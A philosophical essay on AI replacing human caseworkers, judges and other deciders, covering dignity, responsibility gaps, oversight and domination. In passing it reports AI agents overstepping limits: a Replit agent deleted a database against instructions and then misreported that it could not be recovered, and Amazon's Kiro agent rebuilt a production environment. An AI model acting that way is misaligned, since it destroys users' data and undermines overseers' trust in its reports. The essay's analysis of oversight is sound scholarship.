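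Respect may not always require a judgment about the individual. Suppose a hospital has one dialysis machine and two equally suitable patients, and the staff toss a coin. Nobody has judged that the loser should go without, but many people would find the coin more respectful than a doctor who compared the value of the two lives. Susienka could answer that the staff bear the weight, because they chose to toss the coin and have to tell the patient who lost. But then the head of a benefits agency could bear the weight of choosing an AI, and an officer could tell the claimant the outcome. Susienka objects that such arrangements may spread the weight so thinly that nobody notices carrying it. That is a good reason to want a particular person to acknowledge what the decision means for the claimant, but it is less clear why the same person must also have chosen the outcome.

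### Machines that kill

Susienka draws part of her third premise from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. Some opponents argue that being killed by a machine's decision offends a person's dignity, even if he is a lawful target whom a soldier would also have killed. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, took a similar view in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, writing that machines lack morality and mortality and should not have the power of life and death over humans. Governments have debated the question at the UN in Geneva since then. Defenders reply that the weapons might kill fewer bystanders because machines never panic or seek revenge.

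Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015), whom Susienka follows, argue that such machines cannot make moral judgments. They think moral judgment requires at least one of several abilities:

- adjusting one's principles and one's verdicts on particular cases until they fit together;
- perceiving certain facts as moral considerations;
- moral imagination;
- having moral experiences that feel a certain way.

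They hold that a robot could not have any of these abilities, even in principle. That was easier to accept in 2015 than it is now, at least for the first, because a language model will revise a principle when a user gives it a counterexample. They could reply that the model only produces the text of a revision and holds no principles to revise.

Their title also mentions acting for the right reasons, which matters even when everyone agrees about what should happen. Suppose a soldier shoots an enemy he is entitled to shoot, but does it out of hatred for the man's race. Something is wrong with what he did, even though the result is the same as if he had acted for a good reason. A machine would not act out of hatred, but on this view it would not act for good reasons either.

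Robert Sparrow, who co-wrote *The Testimony Gap*, made a related point in 2021. He wrote that "Ethics is personal in a way that science is not", because the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. Advice to forgive, for example, carries more weight from someone who has been wronged.

Even so, a human decision may add little respect in war. An artillery crew may fire at coordinates and never learn who was there. If the crew gave those people no recognition, an autonomous weapon would not deprive them of any. Human decisions to kill can also violate dignity. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners, because killing the passengers would violate their dignity even if they were doomed anyway. Waldron cites the ruling as an example of dignity in Kant's sense, a worth that rules out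 trading some people's lives for others. The court would presumably have objected just as much, and for the same reason, to letting a machine fire.

Doctors and judges, unlike soldiers, already have duties to the people they decide about. A doctor has taken the patient on, and a judge owes the defendant a fair hearing. Susienka thinks this makes handing the decision to an AI worse, because a particular person has failed to do what she owed to another. Doctors and judges also usually have more time. A judge can delay sentencing to read the file, while a person supervising a weapon or a self-driving car may have no chance to take back control.

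But a doctor's duty to her patient includes getting the treatment right. If an AI chooses treatments better than she does, she may fail him by insisting on making the choice herself. And a duty that comes with a post may not exist if no human ever held the post. When a clinic opens with an AI and no doctors, no doctor has abandoned a patient. To object to such a clinic, Susienka would have to say that the community owed its patients a doctor. She thinks citizens have duties to one another, but she doesn't show that these include providing a human decider.

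### Officials who bear no weight

Many human officials would fail Susienka's test. A caseworker with forty files to close before the weekend adds up the points on a form and signs it without thinking about what a refusal will mean for the man with the bad back. Susienka needn't defend her, because claimants can be entitled to respect that officials often fail to give them. But if claimants weren't getting that respect, the agency doesn't deprive them of it by replacing her with an AI.

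Van der Rijt and colleagues face the same difficulty over customer helpdesks. They admit that the stereotypical helpdesk worker recites company policy like a robot, which can be disrespectful in itself. Still, a human worker can care whether a complaint is justified, and some do, whereas a chatbot can only produce the words. So when an AI replaces a caseworker, the claimant may lose a chance of respect.

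How much that matters depends on how good the chance was. With the invented figures used earlier for the benefits agency, the caseworkers were worth keeping only if a machine decision was more than 3 per cent as bad as an error. Suppose that losing a caseworker who bears the weight of the decision is 10 per cent as bad as an error. The agency should keep the caseworkers if they all bear it, but if only one in five does, the average loss is 2 per cent and the agency should install the AI. This calculation leaves out any harm the other four do. An official who could have cared but didn't may insult the claimant. Van der Rijt and colleagues note that most philosophers think something outside the moral community cannot offend anyone's dignity. A claimant who has dealt with many contemptuous officials might therefore prefer the AI to protect his dignity.

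Susienka would rather improve the officials and thinks that turning to AI means giving up on them. This is reasonable advice for a government planning for the next twenty years, but it is not much help to a man whose claim a caseworker is handling this week.

She also considers letting a human check the AI's decisions and overrule them. She doubts that reviewers would overrule it often, given the pressure to conform, and quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, that they may become "moral crumple zones" who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. This is a strong objection to review as agencies are likely to practise it, but it is a prediction based on incentives that an agency could change. The agency could give reviewers an hour for each file, hide the AI's answer until they had written down their own, and never penalise them for disagreeing.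 Susienka adds that review puts distance between the decision-maker and the person affected. But an appeal judge who works from the papers is also distant, and few people would say that she disrespects the parties for that reason alone.

Another objection is that an AI judging everyone would treat everyone as equals. Susienka replies that equal treatment is not enough, because recognition involves another person seeing you as an equal who is in a vulnerable position. This reply depends on her second premise, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that premise.

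Some people would prefer an AI, perhaps because human judges have treated them unfairly, and she does not want to stop them from having one. People can therefore waive the right to a human decision, much as a patient can choose not to hear a prognosis. She also allows that a society might sometimes accept AI decisions as the best option available, for instance when the alternative is a long delay. So the right is not absolute, and the head of the agency can weigh it against other considerations after all.

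### If an AI could bear the weight

Susienka expects critics to object that her argument unfairly assumes AI systems are not moral agents. She accepts that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but sees no reason to think that more autonomous systems will be capable of self-reflection or recognising others. She doesn't say what evidence would change her mind.

The argument also depends on which of the missing capacities is essential. An AI might one day understand what prison does to a person, and take responsibility for sending someone there, without having a body or being able to go to prison itself. This AI could bear the moral weight of the decision if that only requires moral agency, but not if it requires sharing human vulnerability, however wise and conscientious the AI was. But requiring shared human vulnerability comes close to simply requiring that the decider be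 human, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

Susienka also replies that even if an AI could bear the weight, it would lack the obligations that human beings have to one another. But judges acquire their obligations to particular defendants when a court assigns them a case, and she does not explain why an AI that was a moral agent couldn't acquire them in the same way. She could say that judges must belong to the same political community as the people they judge, but several small countries appoint foreign judges, and this doesn't seem to offend anyone's dignity.

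### What people lose by handing decisions over

Susienka's second claim is that people who hand such decisions to AI degrade their own dignity. Following Martha Nussbaum, she means that they keep their human worth but stop developing capacities that are part of a life worthy of it. A judge who has to sentence people keeps facing the question of whether the law is just, and she may begin to doubt a statute after sending a third teenager to prison under it. Jurors sometimes refuse to convict under a law they think is wrong. Susienka also cites John Dewey, who argued in 1937 that democracies break down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society.

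Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, presents a similar worry as a dilemma. People may be glad to let machines make hard moral decisions, because such decisions are stressful and can end in guilt. They would then become "mere moral patients", who decide very little. She draws on John Danaher, who describes going along with a system's recommendations as a minimal kind of agency, akin to "rubber-stamping". But automated decisions might also greatly reduce the harm people do to one another. Berber does not think the choice is all or nothing, but she says nobody has a principled way to decide how much agency to give up for less harm.

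Gregory Kaebnick distinguishes moral thinking from technical work that an AI could take over. In the Hastings Center's *What Does AI Jesus Teach Us?*, he discusses a Swiss church that put an animated Jesus, powered by ChatGPT, in a confessional to answer visitors' questions. He doesn't mind visitors using it to search theological writings, but he finds it troubling if they let it do their moral thinking. He argues that people must settle moral rules together, much as citizens must authorise public policy. He would let a reliable AI take over mostly technical work, and he counts generating diagnoses as work of that kind.

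These arguments may support keeping human legislators better than they support keeping human caseworkers. Most citizens never sentence anybody or decide a benefits claim, and they could still debate and vote on the rules if an AI applied them. Susienka can reply that people often discover what is wrong with a rule by applying it. That is true, but an agency could also learn it from complaints or from officials who study a sample of cases.

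The larger problem is that other people may be harmed for the sake of the official's moral development. Suppose the agency keeps a caseworker who is less accurate than the AI so that she can go on exercising her judgment, and a man loses his benefit because of her mistake. It would be odd to defend this in the name of dignity, given Kant's rule against using people merely as means. So the second claim is strongest where the human decides about as well as the AI, or where the people affected would accept some extra errors.

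Claimants may have their own dignity to protect. Van der Rijt and colleagues argue that treating a chatbot as a moral equal is a failure of self-respect, because the user acknowledges the authority of something that cannot acknowledge the user's authority in return. They compare it to the story that the emperor Caligula wanted to make his horse Incitatus a consul. A horse in the senate might be funny, but having to heed its advice would humiliate the senators. Giving a machine commands, as one does at a cash machine, is harmless, but complaining to it is more troubling because a complaint asks for sincere acknowledgment that something was wrong.

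On this view, the man with the bad back can fill in the AI's form without losing self-respect, but he debases himself if he pleads with it or apologises for missing an appointment. If he needs the money, he has little choice, and van der Rijt and colleagues think this pressure makes the problem worse. One could object that he might be polite to the AI only because it works, just as a prisoner might flatter a guard he despises. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that users may reduce the risk of debasing themselves by thinking of a chatbot as a mere search tool, but say its humanlike manner makes this difficult. An agency could help by not letting its AI say it is sorry.

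### Whether the dignity of a post passes to an AI

Tamez and Symons (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, deny that a machine can have the dignity of an office. If they are right, claimants who owed a caseworker courtesy because of her post do not owe it on that basis to the AI that replaces her. Tamez and Symons first set human dignity aside, arguing that AI cannot affect something that nobody can lose. This does not refute Susienka's argument, because she agrees that people can't lose their human dignity and objects that they may not get the respect it calls for. Tamez and Symons also say that leaving frail people in the care of robots arguably fails to honour their dignity, even if it makes them more comfortable. So they go too far when they call human dignity irrelevant to concerns about AI.

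On their account, the dignity of a judge's office comes from her appointment and depends on public respect, on rituals such as wearing robes, and on her own conduct. She can damage it by taking bribes or not knowing the law. They imagine a stranger who spits near the feet of an appellate judge named Cynthia as she walks to lunch. Because he doesn't know who she is, he insults her as a person but does not lower her status as a judge.

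The Romans ascribed *dignitas* to institutions as well as people. Tamez and Symons hold that only persons can have it, because the holder's conduct maintains or erodes it. This would mean that an AI could receive all of a judge's powers without her dignity. But they also say that some of the dignity belongs to the position itself, and that it exists only because of social conventions. If so, they need to explain why a convention could not confer it on a machine.

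Waldron's examples of a judge's dignity include the offence of contempt of court, gowns and wigs, formal modes of address, and the Polish constitution's promise that judges' pay will be consistent with the dignity of their office. He adds that a judge's status also includes her powers and responsibilities. An AI has no use for a salary or a wig. A law against disrupting its hearings would still make sense, but mainly to protect the proceedings and the people taking part. This suggests that when an AI takes over, whatever remains of the dignity of the office belongs to the court, much as British benefits decisions belong to the Secretary of State even when a computer makes them. If so, Tamez and Symons are right about the AI but wrong that only persons can have this kind of dignity.

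Litigants would also be relieved if the dignity stayed with the court. A litigant who had to call an AI "Your Honour" and mean it would be in much the same position as Caligula's senators. One might reply that deferring to an office doesn't mean treating its holder as special, as when a soldier salutes an officer he dislikes. But the officer is expected to return the salute, so the holder also has a part in the exchange.

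Tamez and Symons are more concerned about human judges who rely on AI. They think a judge's dignity depends heavily on her giving reasons, and that she loses it if she gives too much authority to a system whose workings she can't explain. She then oversees a machine's outputs, and may gradually lose the ability to reason through a case herself. They accept AI in courts if it serves as something like a clerk and the judge makes the final decision. They doubt it could replace a trusted colleague, whose disagreement pushes a judge to think again.

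But judges do not always give reasons, and juries deliberate in secret. Tamez and Symons answer that people trust these procedures and can identify someone who is responsible for the decision. It seems, then, that a court can keep its dignity without giving reasons, as long as the public trusts it and somebody takes responsibility. A judge who studied an AI's draft, agreed with it and defended it in public might meet both conditions.

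Tamez and Symons also consider whether fairer sentences and fewer people in prison would justify a loss of status for judges. They reply that existing tools do not yet offer large enough benefits. This reply would fail if the tools became good enough, and it does not work against an AI that is assumed to be at least as accurate as a judge. The status of judges matters to a defendant mainly because it helps courts to treat him fairly. If a more accurate system would have kept him out of prison, he is unlikely to think that preserving judges' dignity justified sending him there. He may care more about having a judge who can explain the sentence and answer his objections, which they also regard as part of a fair procedure.

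## Whether an AI can answer for its decisions

Someone is answerable for a decision if other people can rightly ask them to justify it and blame them if they can't. Judges have to answer for their sentences, and caseworkers for their refusals, because their roles require it. If only a moral agent can answer for decisions, an AI that is not a moral agent could have all of a caseworker's powers and decide claims better than she did, but still not fill her whole role. So one has to ask both what duties the role includes and what kind of being can perform them.

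Unlike Susienka's objection about moral weight, worries about answerability usually start from a decision that goes wrong.

### The responsibility gap

People are normally responsible only for what they can control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates this with a candle. If a man burns down his house while using a candle in the ordinary way, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no buyer expects a candle to explode.

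Machines that learn don't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. Nobody told it to do this. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since the sale, and that any system that learns by trial and error will make some errors. If nobody had enough control over the lift, it would be unjust to blame anybody. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

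The language models agencies might use today mostly stop learning before their release, but their developers still can't predict what a model will decide about a particular claim. They can estimate how often it will be wrong. Such estimates seem to matter for responsibility, although Matthias thinks they don't help because they guarantee nothing about the individual case. If the head of a benefits agency installs a system knowing that it will get about 500 of its 10,000 claims wrong each year, she has chosen to run that risk, and those 500 claimants can reasonably ask her why. It would be harsher to blame her for each refusal as though she had made it herself.

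In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they control it no more than parents control their adult children. The officer who launched it accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery that may land off target. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and the more the aircraft really chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

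The remaining candidate for blame is the aircraft itself. Sparrow thinks we can blame something only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. The suffering must also matter morally, so that if we punished the machine for something it hadn't done, we would owe it redress. Such a machine would have moral standing, and its own side would have to care about its destruction as much as about a soldier's death. On this view, an AI cannot be to blame for anything unless people can also wrong it. Someone who thinks blame requires only a grasp of moral reasons would disagree, and people do blame the dead, whom nobody can punish.

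Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't control them but too young to blame. He concludes that using the weapons is wrong, because an army owes even its enemies somebody who can answer for their deaths. But the comparison may also support the opposite view, since most people blame a commander who sends children into battle, and blame him more than one who sends adults. Sparrow could reply that they blame him for using children, which is a different wrong from shooting the civilians the children shot. Still, this kind of blame may be enough for a claimant who wants to know who put an unreliable machine in charge of his benefit.

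### Reasons, blame, money and removal

Suppose the AI caseworker wrongly refuses the man with the bad back, and he goes without his benefit for six months. He may want an explanation, someone to blame, the missing money, or an assurance that whatever made the mistake will stop deciding claims. People often call all of these "responsibility", but Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, lists the gaps in public explanation, blame and compensation separately.

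The AI can produce an explanation, but if Sparrow and Flenady are right that giving a reason means taking responsibility for it, producing an explanation does not amount to giving a reason. The explanation may also be false. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe a coding agent from the company Replit that wiped a user's database in 2025 and told him that he could not restore it, though he later did so himself. They therefore want a system's actions to be logged as they happen, since the system that caused the harm may also make up the explanation. An official can explain a refusal if she has read the file. Brand and Nannini (2023) point out in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* that if she approved it without knowing the AI's grounds, her only reason is the AI's output. The agency can explain its rules and why it chose the system, and it can have someone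 review the file again.

It is harder to give the claimant someone to blame. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, notes that we may resent a person who punches us but not a cat that bites us, because the cat doesn't grasp moral reasons. She thinks that confronting a wrongdoer can help a victim come to terms with what happened, and that accusing a computer is almost as absurd as accusing a heart attack of violating someone's right to life. The official is to blame only if she did something wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether an agency can itself be to blame or only the people who run it. How much the claimant loses without someone to blame depends on an older dispute about how important attitudes such as resentment are to responsibility in general. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that this is a key question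 in the debate about responsibility gaps.

Compensation is easier, because the payer needn't be at fault. An AI has no money unless the law lets it own some, and few officials could afford to pay, but their agency can. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia awarded Jake Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. According to Medsker and Virmani, the airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. If the tribunal had agreed, Moffatt would have had a claim against something with no money. A victim is even worse off if there is no company to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which people come to trust a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute, and continue to do so after the AI's owner is gone.

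An agency can remove an AI by switching it off, which protects later claimants even if it doesn't punish anyone. But an AI that decides every claim may be too important to switch off, whereas an agency with forty caseworkers can lose one and carry on. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a government may come to depend on a single supplier that could go bankrupt or use the system as leverage. The agency can still dismiss the manager who bought the AI, and voters can remove the minister.

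So an institution can provide most of what the claimant might want. The doubtful item is blame.

### Whether anything is missing

Even before the AI took over, the claimant may not often have had someone to blame, because many of the caseworkers' errors were honest mistakes for which nobody could fairly blame them. Suppose that 700 of their 800 wrong decisions a year were honest mistakes and 100 came from carelessness or spite. When the AI takes over, those 100 disappear, and so do the people to blame for them. Claimants could hardly complain about that. They could complain if someone else had been careless instead, such as a manager who never tested the system, but then that manager would be to blame.

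Daniel Tigard, whose view Danaher discusses, would say that there is no responsibility gap. If the machine can't be to blame and no human is, then nobody deserved blame. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) also denies the gap, calling it a "mirage", but argues that because an AI can bear no responsibility, all of it falls on the designers, deployers and operators. This doesn't follow, because an earthquake can't bear responsibility either, and its victims often have nobody to blame.

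Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. A minister might write the same "blank check" for an AI caseworker. Claimants would then have someone who owed them an apology or, after serious failures, a resignation, and holding her to this would be fair because she had volunteered. But agreeing to take the blame wouldn't make her guilty of what the AI did, just as paying her son's speeding fine doesn't make a mother guilty of speeding.

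Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* by separating being answerable for a harm from being to blame for it. In their example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent manage her correspondence, and it declines so many meetings that a student loses his supervision. In Hohfeld's terms, the student has a power to demand an account from her, and she has a liability to give one. This holds even if she set the agent up carefully and could not have foreseen the result, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions against that kind of harm. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The company that built the agent may also have to answer, but this doesn't reduce her liability.

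This is a good reply to Matthias about explanations, since it no longer matters whether anyone controlled the particular act. It doesn't guarantee that the student will have someone to blame, and Baum and colleagues leave open who should compensate him.

For Alrawashdeh, it depends on the kind of decision. A hospital that writes guidelines for its emergency department makes an original decision, and a nurse who applies them makes a derivative one. If the nurse follows them and puts a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while waiting, any blame belongs to whoever wrote the guidelines. Alrawashdeh sees good reasons to let computers make derivative decisions, as long as a person is willing to take responsibility. She counts a judge's decisions as derivative, which is doubtful in the hard cases that concern Afrouzi. Her argument also has a gap, because it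 traces responsibility back to whoever wrote the rules only when the decider has applied them correctly. A nurse who misreads the guidelines is responsible for the mistake, but a computer that misreads them raises the same problem as the lift.

### Choices that nobody should have to answer for

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option leaves a moral obligation unmet. A doctor who can save either a patient of 80 or a patient of 50 owes treatment to both, so she fails one whichever she chooses. People who make such choices may feel guilty whatever they do, and others may blame them unfairly. If a machine chooses, nobody has to face that guilt or blame. But this benefit disappears if everyone then looks for a human to blame, so Danaher would leave the gap open. A lottery would also spare the doctor. Danaher thinks lotteries are sometimes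 right, but that other choices, such as dividing money among hospitals, require weighing many considerations.

The danger is that organisations will pass off ordinary failures as tragic choices. Danaher cites Rubel and colleagues, who accuse Facebook of using its algorithm's complexity to excuse antisemitic advertising on its platform. He wants organisations to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they hand it over, and he suggests insurance funds to compensate people who suffer unexpected harm.

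Few benefits decisions would qualify as tragic choices. The man with the bad back either meets the conditions or doesn't, and refusing him by mistake harms him without serving any competing good. Where a choice is tragic, Danaher's argument is mainly about the burden on the doctor, and Susienka would say that the patients deserve a doctor who feels that burden. The family of the patient who died may not want to blame anyone, but they will probably still want to know why the machine chose as it did. The hospital can tell them that without assigning blame.

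### The AI as part of the institution

Schmitz and Bryson think that whether an agency has responsibility gaps depends on how people design it. Civil servants already carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules, in return for setting their own convictions aside, while elected politicians answer to the public. An official can cite a procedure to justify a refusal, and nobody concludes that the procedure is responsible. Schmitz and Bryson want AI to have the same role in an agency as a procedure. They compare it to the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of a body, since it would make officials more capable without setting the agency's goals. On this view, AI is not a moral subject or a candidate to replace a caseworker entirely.

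What they fear is an ethics sink, a responsibility gap that people overlook because they mistakenly treat the AI as a moral agent. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would have created something like one. To prevent this, Schmitz and Bryson propose a moral agency framework with three rules:

1. Humans must be accountable for every decision that an AI makes or affects.
2. Those humans must be able to check that the AI's output is correct.
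3. The agency must not use AI where it would weaken the agency's ability to carry out legislation faithfully or to provide stability over the long term.

The third rule exists partly because officials differ in their moral outlook, and some will question an instruction or report wrongdoing. An agency that replaces them all with one system may have nobody left to object to a cruel policy.

The second rule is the hardest to follow. Schmitz and Bryson say that people can check an AI without understanding its inner workings. If it highlights the disputed points in two documents, someone can read the documents and see whether it found the right ones. But checking a decision on a disability claim means assessing the claim again. Matthias described this difficulty in 2004, using the example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available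 to verify every diagnosis, he wrote, nobody would need the machine.

An agency could instead reassess a sample of claims, say 500 out of 10,000. It would then have a fair idea of how often the AI is wrong, and could answer for its decision to use the AI. It wouldn't know which of the other 9,500 decisions were wrong, so it would also need officials who will reopen a file when a claimant asks. Claimants who never complain would get no answer from a person, but the caseworkers the AI replaced seldom had to defend their decisions to such claimants either.

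### The person who signs

Many organisations prefer to have a person approve each decision. This gives the claimant someone to name, but that person may have had little control over what happened. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technical system, because the blame falls on the nearest human operator.

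One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators relied on the level in a tank. The tank stayed full, and they shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had given them a misleading control room, and the managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

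Medsker and Virmani see the same pattern in an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect, deleted and rebuilt the production environment, and customers in mainland China lost a service for 13 hours. Amazon called this user error because an engineer's permissions were too broad. Medsker and Virmani say that no human could have prevented it. That may be true of the minutes after the agent started, but whoever set the permissions could have narrowed them, as Medsker and Virmani themselves recommend. Somebody may well have had to answer for the outage, though not necessarily the person closest to it.

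A caseworker who signs the AI's letters without opening the files could easily become a crumple zone, losing her job over a wrong refusal that she had no real say in. To be answerable, she would need information, time and power. Medsker and Virmani set out what each involves.

The person reviewing a refusal proposed by an AI has to know why the system proposed it, what data it used, and whether anyone can reverse the decision later. A summary written by the AI may not be enough, because it could leave out a doctor's letter that would have changed the reviewer's mind. Sparrow raises the same problem about fighter pilots whose displays mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If the computer wrongly marks an aircraft as a foe and the pilot fires at it, the pilot makes the final decision, but the computer has already made the more important one by misidentifying the aircraft.

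She also has to be able to say no. Medsker and Virmani want the system's design to guarantee this by holding each letter until she approves it. A written instruction isn't enough, since the Replit agent had one telling it not to touch the database and did so anyway. Managers could still undermine her by setting targets she can meet only by agreeing.

Sparrow expects air combat to become too fast for human decisions. If there is no time to approve what a machine does, only the people who set its limits beforehand can answer for it. A benefits letter can wait for a human to review it, but the review costs money. Suppose reading a file properly takes 45 minutes and a caseworker has 1,500 working hours a year. Reading 10,000 files then takes 7,500 hours, or five full-time caseworkers, perhaps nearly as many as the agency had before it bought the AI. At three minutes a file, the work takes 500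 hours, and one person can do it in four months. Baum and colleagues would call such a quick review "oversight theatre", and they insist that the time and attention are not optional.

The agency could save some of the money honestly by having caseworkers read only the refusals. If 3,000 of the 10,000 claims are refused, this would take 2,250 hours, or one and a half posts. Nobody would read the awards, but claimants who receive their money rarely ask anyone to justify the decision. Taxpayers might ask, and the agency would have to rely on its sample to answer them.

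## Whether being ruled by a machine makes anyone an inferior

The arguments about dignity and answerability treat the fact that an AI is not a person as a drawback, but it could also be an advantage. The man with the bad back depends on a caseworker who may take a dislike to him, so he laughs at her jokes and doesn't mention that she kept him waiting. If an AI decides his claim, he has nobody to flatter. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue on similar grounds that people become freer and more equal when governments replace officials' discretion with automated systems. They include any technology, simple or complicated, that leaves officials with fewer choices to make, from cameras that issue traffic tickets to algorithms that decide bail.

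They draw on two traditions in political philosophy. Republicans, in the sense that goes back to ancient Rome, think being free means not being at anyone else's mercy. Social egalitarians think nobody should rank above anybody else. Both traditions concern how people stand towards one another, and those relations can go wrong even when everyone is well off.

### A master who never interferes

The usual republican example is a slave whose master is kind and lets her do as she likes. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, she would be free. The philosopher Philip Pettit, a leading republican, says that she is not, because she does as she likes only for as long as her master is willing. He calls this domination. On his account, as Sparks and Jayaram present it, X dominates you if three conditions hold:

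1. X is an agent. An economic system may put people under pressure, but it doesn't dominate them.
2. X is able to interfere intentionally in your choices. A flood can ruin your plans, but it doesn't mean to.
3. X's power is arbitrary, which means at least that nobody controls how X uses it.

A person who has the power to interfere in someone else's choices dominates her even if he never uses it. In an example from Pettit (2026), *Domination and Subordination*, an employer could sack a worker for speaking out at election time but lets her say what she wants. She still speaks only by his permission, even if she doesn't know about his power. If she learns of it years later, she learns that she was less free than she thought. Pettit thinks people are secure enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which doesn't require complete protection from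 other people.

The traditional remedy is the rule of law, since an official who applies a law is not supposed to impose her own will. But whoever interprets a vague law has discretion. Pettit accepts this discretion if citizens can contest the official's decisions, have good reason to trust her, and share control of the laws equally, and if the laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept. A citizen who loses can then attribute the loss to bad luck. Sparks and Jayaram think these conditions are not enough. They imagine a law that meets all of them and lets police officers search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Because the phrase is vague, the authorities will often defer to the officer, so whether he searches you still depends largely on his choice.

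Some argue that an automated system can't dominate anyone because it has no will or intentions. It applies its rules without discretion, and people can't change its decisions by angering it.

Niko Kolodny, another political philosopher, thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with having a master. In his view, each person has a claim against standing in a "relation of inferiority" to another person. Someone can be an inferior by having less power or authority, or by receiving less regard, such as courtesy. Not every such inequality is objectionable. Wilson (2024), in a review of Kolodny's *The Pecking Order*, lists some factors that make one less so, for instance that it is brief, that people can escape it, or that the two people are equals in some other relationship, as a caseworker and a claimant might be as voters. Kolodny also wants officials to have no more discretion than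 the purpose of their office requires, and an AI might help limit it.

Kolodny's view implies an even simpler defence of the AI. He holds that only natural persons can be someone's superior, and that it is "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body such as a state. He has also written favourably of laws inherited from earlier generations, because the living have no ongoing relations with the dead and so can't be their inferiors. Sparks and Jayaram say the same of automated systems. If they are right, the claimant can't be the AI's inferior.

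The claim that automation removes discretion is less secure. It is true of a traffic camera, but a language model that decides whether a man is "unable to work" has to interpret a vague phrase, much as the police officer does. If the model interprets it harshly, one can still say that the claimant isn't subject to anybody's will. But he can't easily predict the decision, and Sparks and Jayaram count predictability among the main benefits of automation.

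### The people behind the machine

One objection is that the AI carries out the will of whoever built or installed it. Officials could use their discretion to choose a system that reflects their priorities. Sparks and Jayaram reply that this is still an improvement, because the officials have to settle the criteria in advance. They cite the republican Frank Lovett, who argues that once the powerful have to govern by public rules, everyone else knows what to expect and no longer needs to seek their favour. A minister who despises claimants could make the AI harsh towards all of them, but she couldn't easily single out a claimant who had been rude to her.

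This reply shows only that there would be less domination, so Sparks and Jayaram add conditions for removing the rest. The people's representatives must introduce the system, citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and those decisions must depend only on factors that everyone can accept as relevant. A bank's lending algorithm would fail these conditions because it just encodes what the bankers want. A government system could meet them, and would then be an ideal public servant with no agenda of its own.

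These are close to Pettit's conditions for human officials. If they hold, Pettit would say that human caseworkers don't dominate anyone either, so the AI has no advantage in principle. Sparks and Jayaram can still claim a practical advantage, because it is hard to ensure that thousands of officials deserve trust. But claimants would then need to trust the supplier's engineers, whom they never meet.

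Kolodny's view faces the same difficulty. He observes that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". So although nobody can be inferior to the state, someone can be inferior to the people who make its decisions. Similarly, it seems that the claimant doesn't rank below an AI, but he may rank below the people who decided how it would treat him.

Another objection is that domination doesn't require a dominator. Dorothea Gädeke describes a mugger waiting in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower a man as easily as a woman, but if he attacked a man, the authorities would punish him. She concludes that the men in the park are not dominated, and that the women are dominated by the unequal standing their society gives them, whether or not a mugger is there. Vincent Chiao similarly thinks a law permitting slavery is wrong mainly because it marks the slave as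 a subordinate, and less because it exposes her to the master's interference. If they are right, the domination may persist even without the official's will.

Sparks and Jayaram answer that automation helps with status too. An official can interpret a rule in bad faith to benefit herself or her friends, whereas a machine may interpret it badly but has no ends of its own to serve. Its designers can also restrict it to relevant factors more reliably than anyone can restrict a person. This answer addresses how the AI treats people, but not how the government chooses who has to deal with an AI. Suppose a government gives AI caseworkers to people who claim disability benefits and human ones to people with complicated tax affairs. Even if the AI treats every claimant impartially, the claimants could reasonably conclude that the government thinks they are worth less of an official's time.

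### Robot judges and robot defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer an egalitarian argument for keeping human judges. They expect that machines will eventually stop making the errors that people now catch, so their argument doesn't depend on who decides better. It rests on role-reversibility, their term for the principle that in a democracy, those who make decisions should be open to the same kind of decision themselves. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury, though they don't claim that juries came about for this reason. A juror who convicts a man of drunk driving can think "there but for the grace of god", and this lets her see the verdict as something citizens do to themselves.

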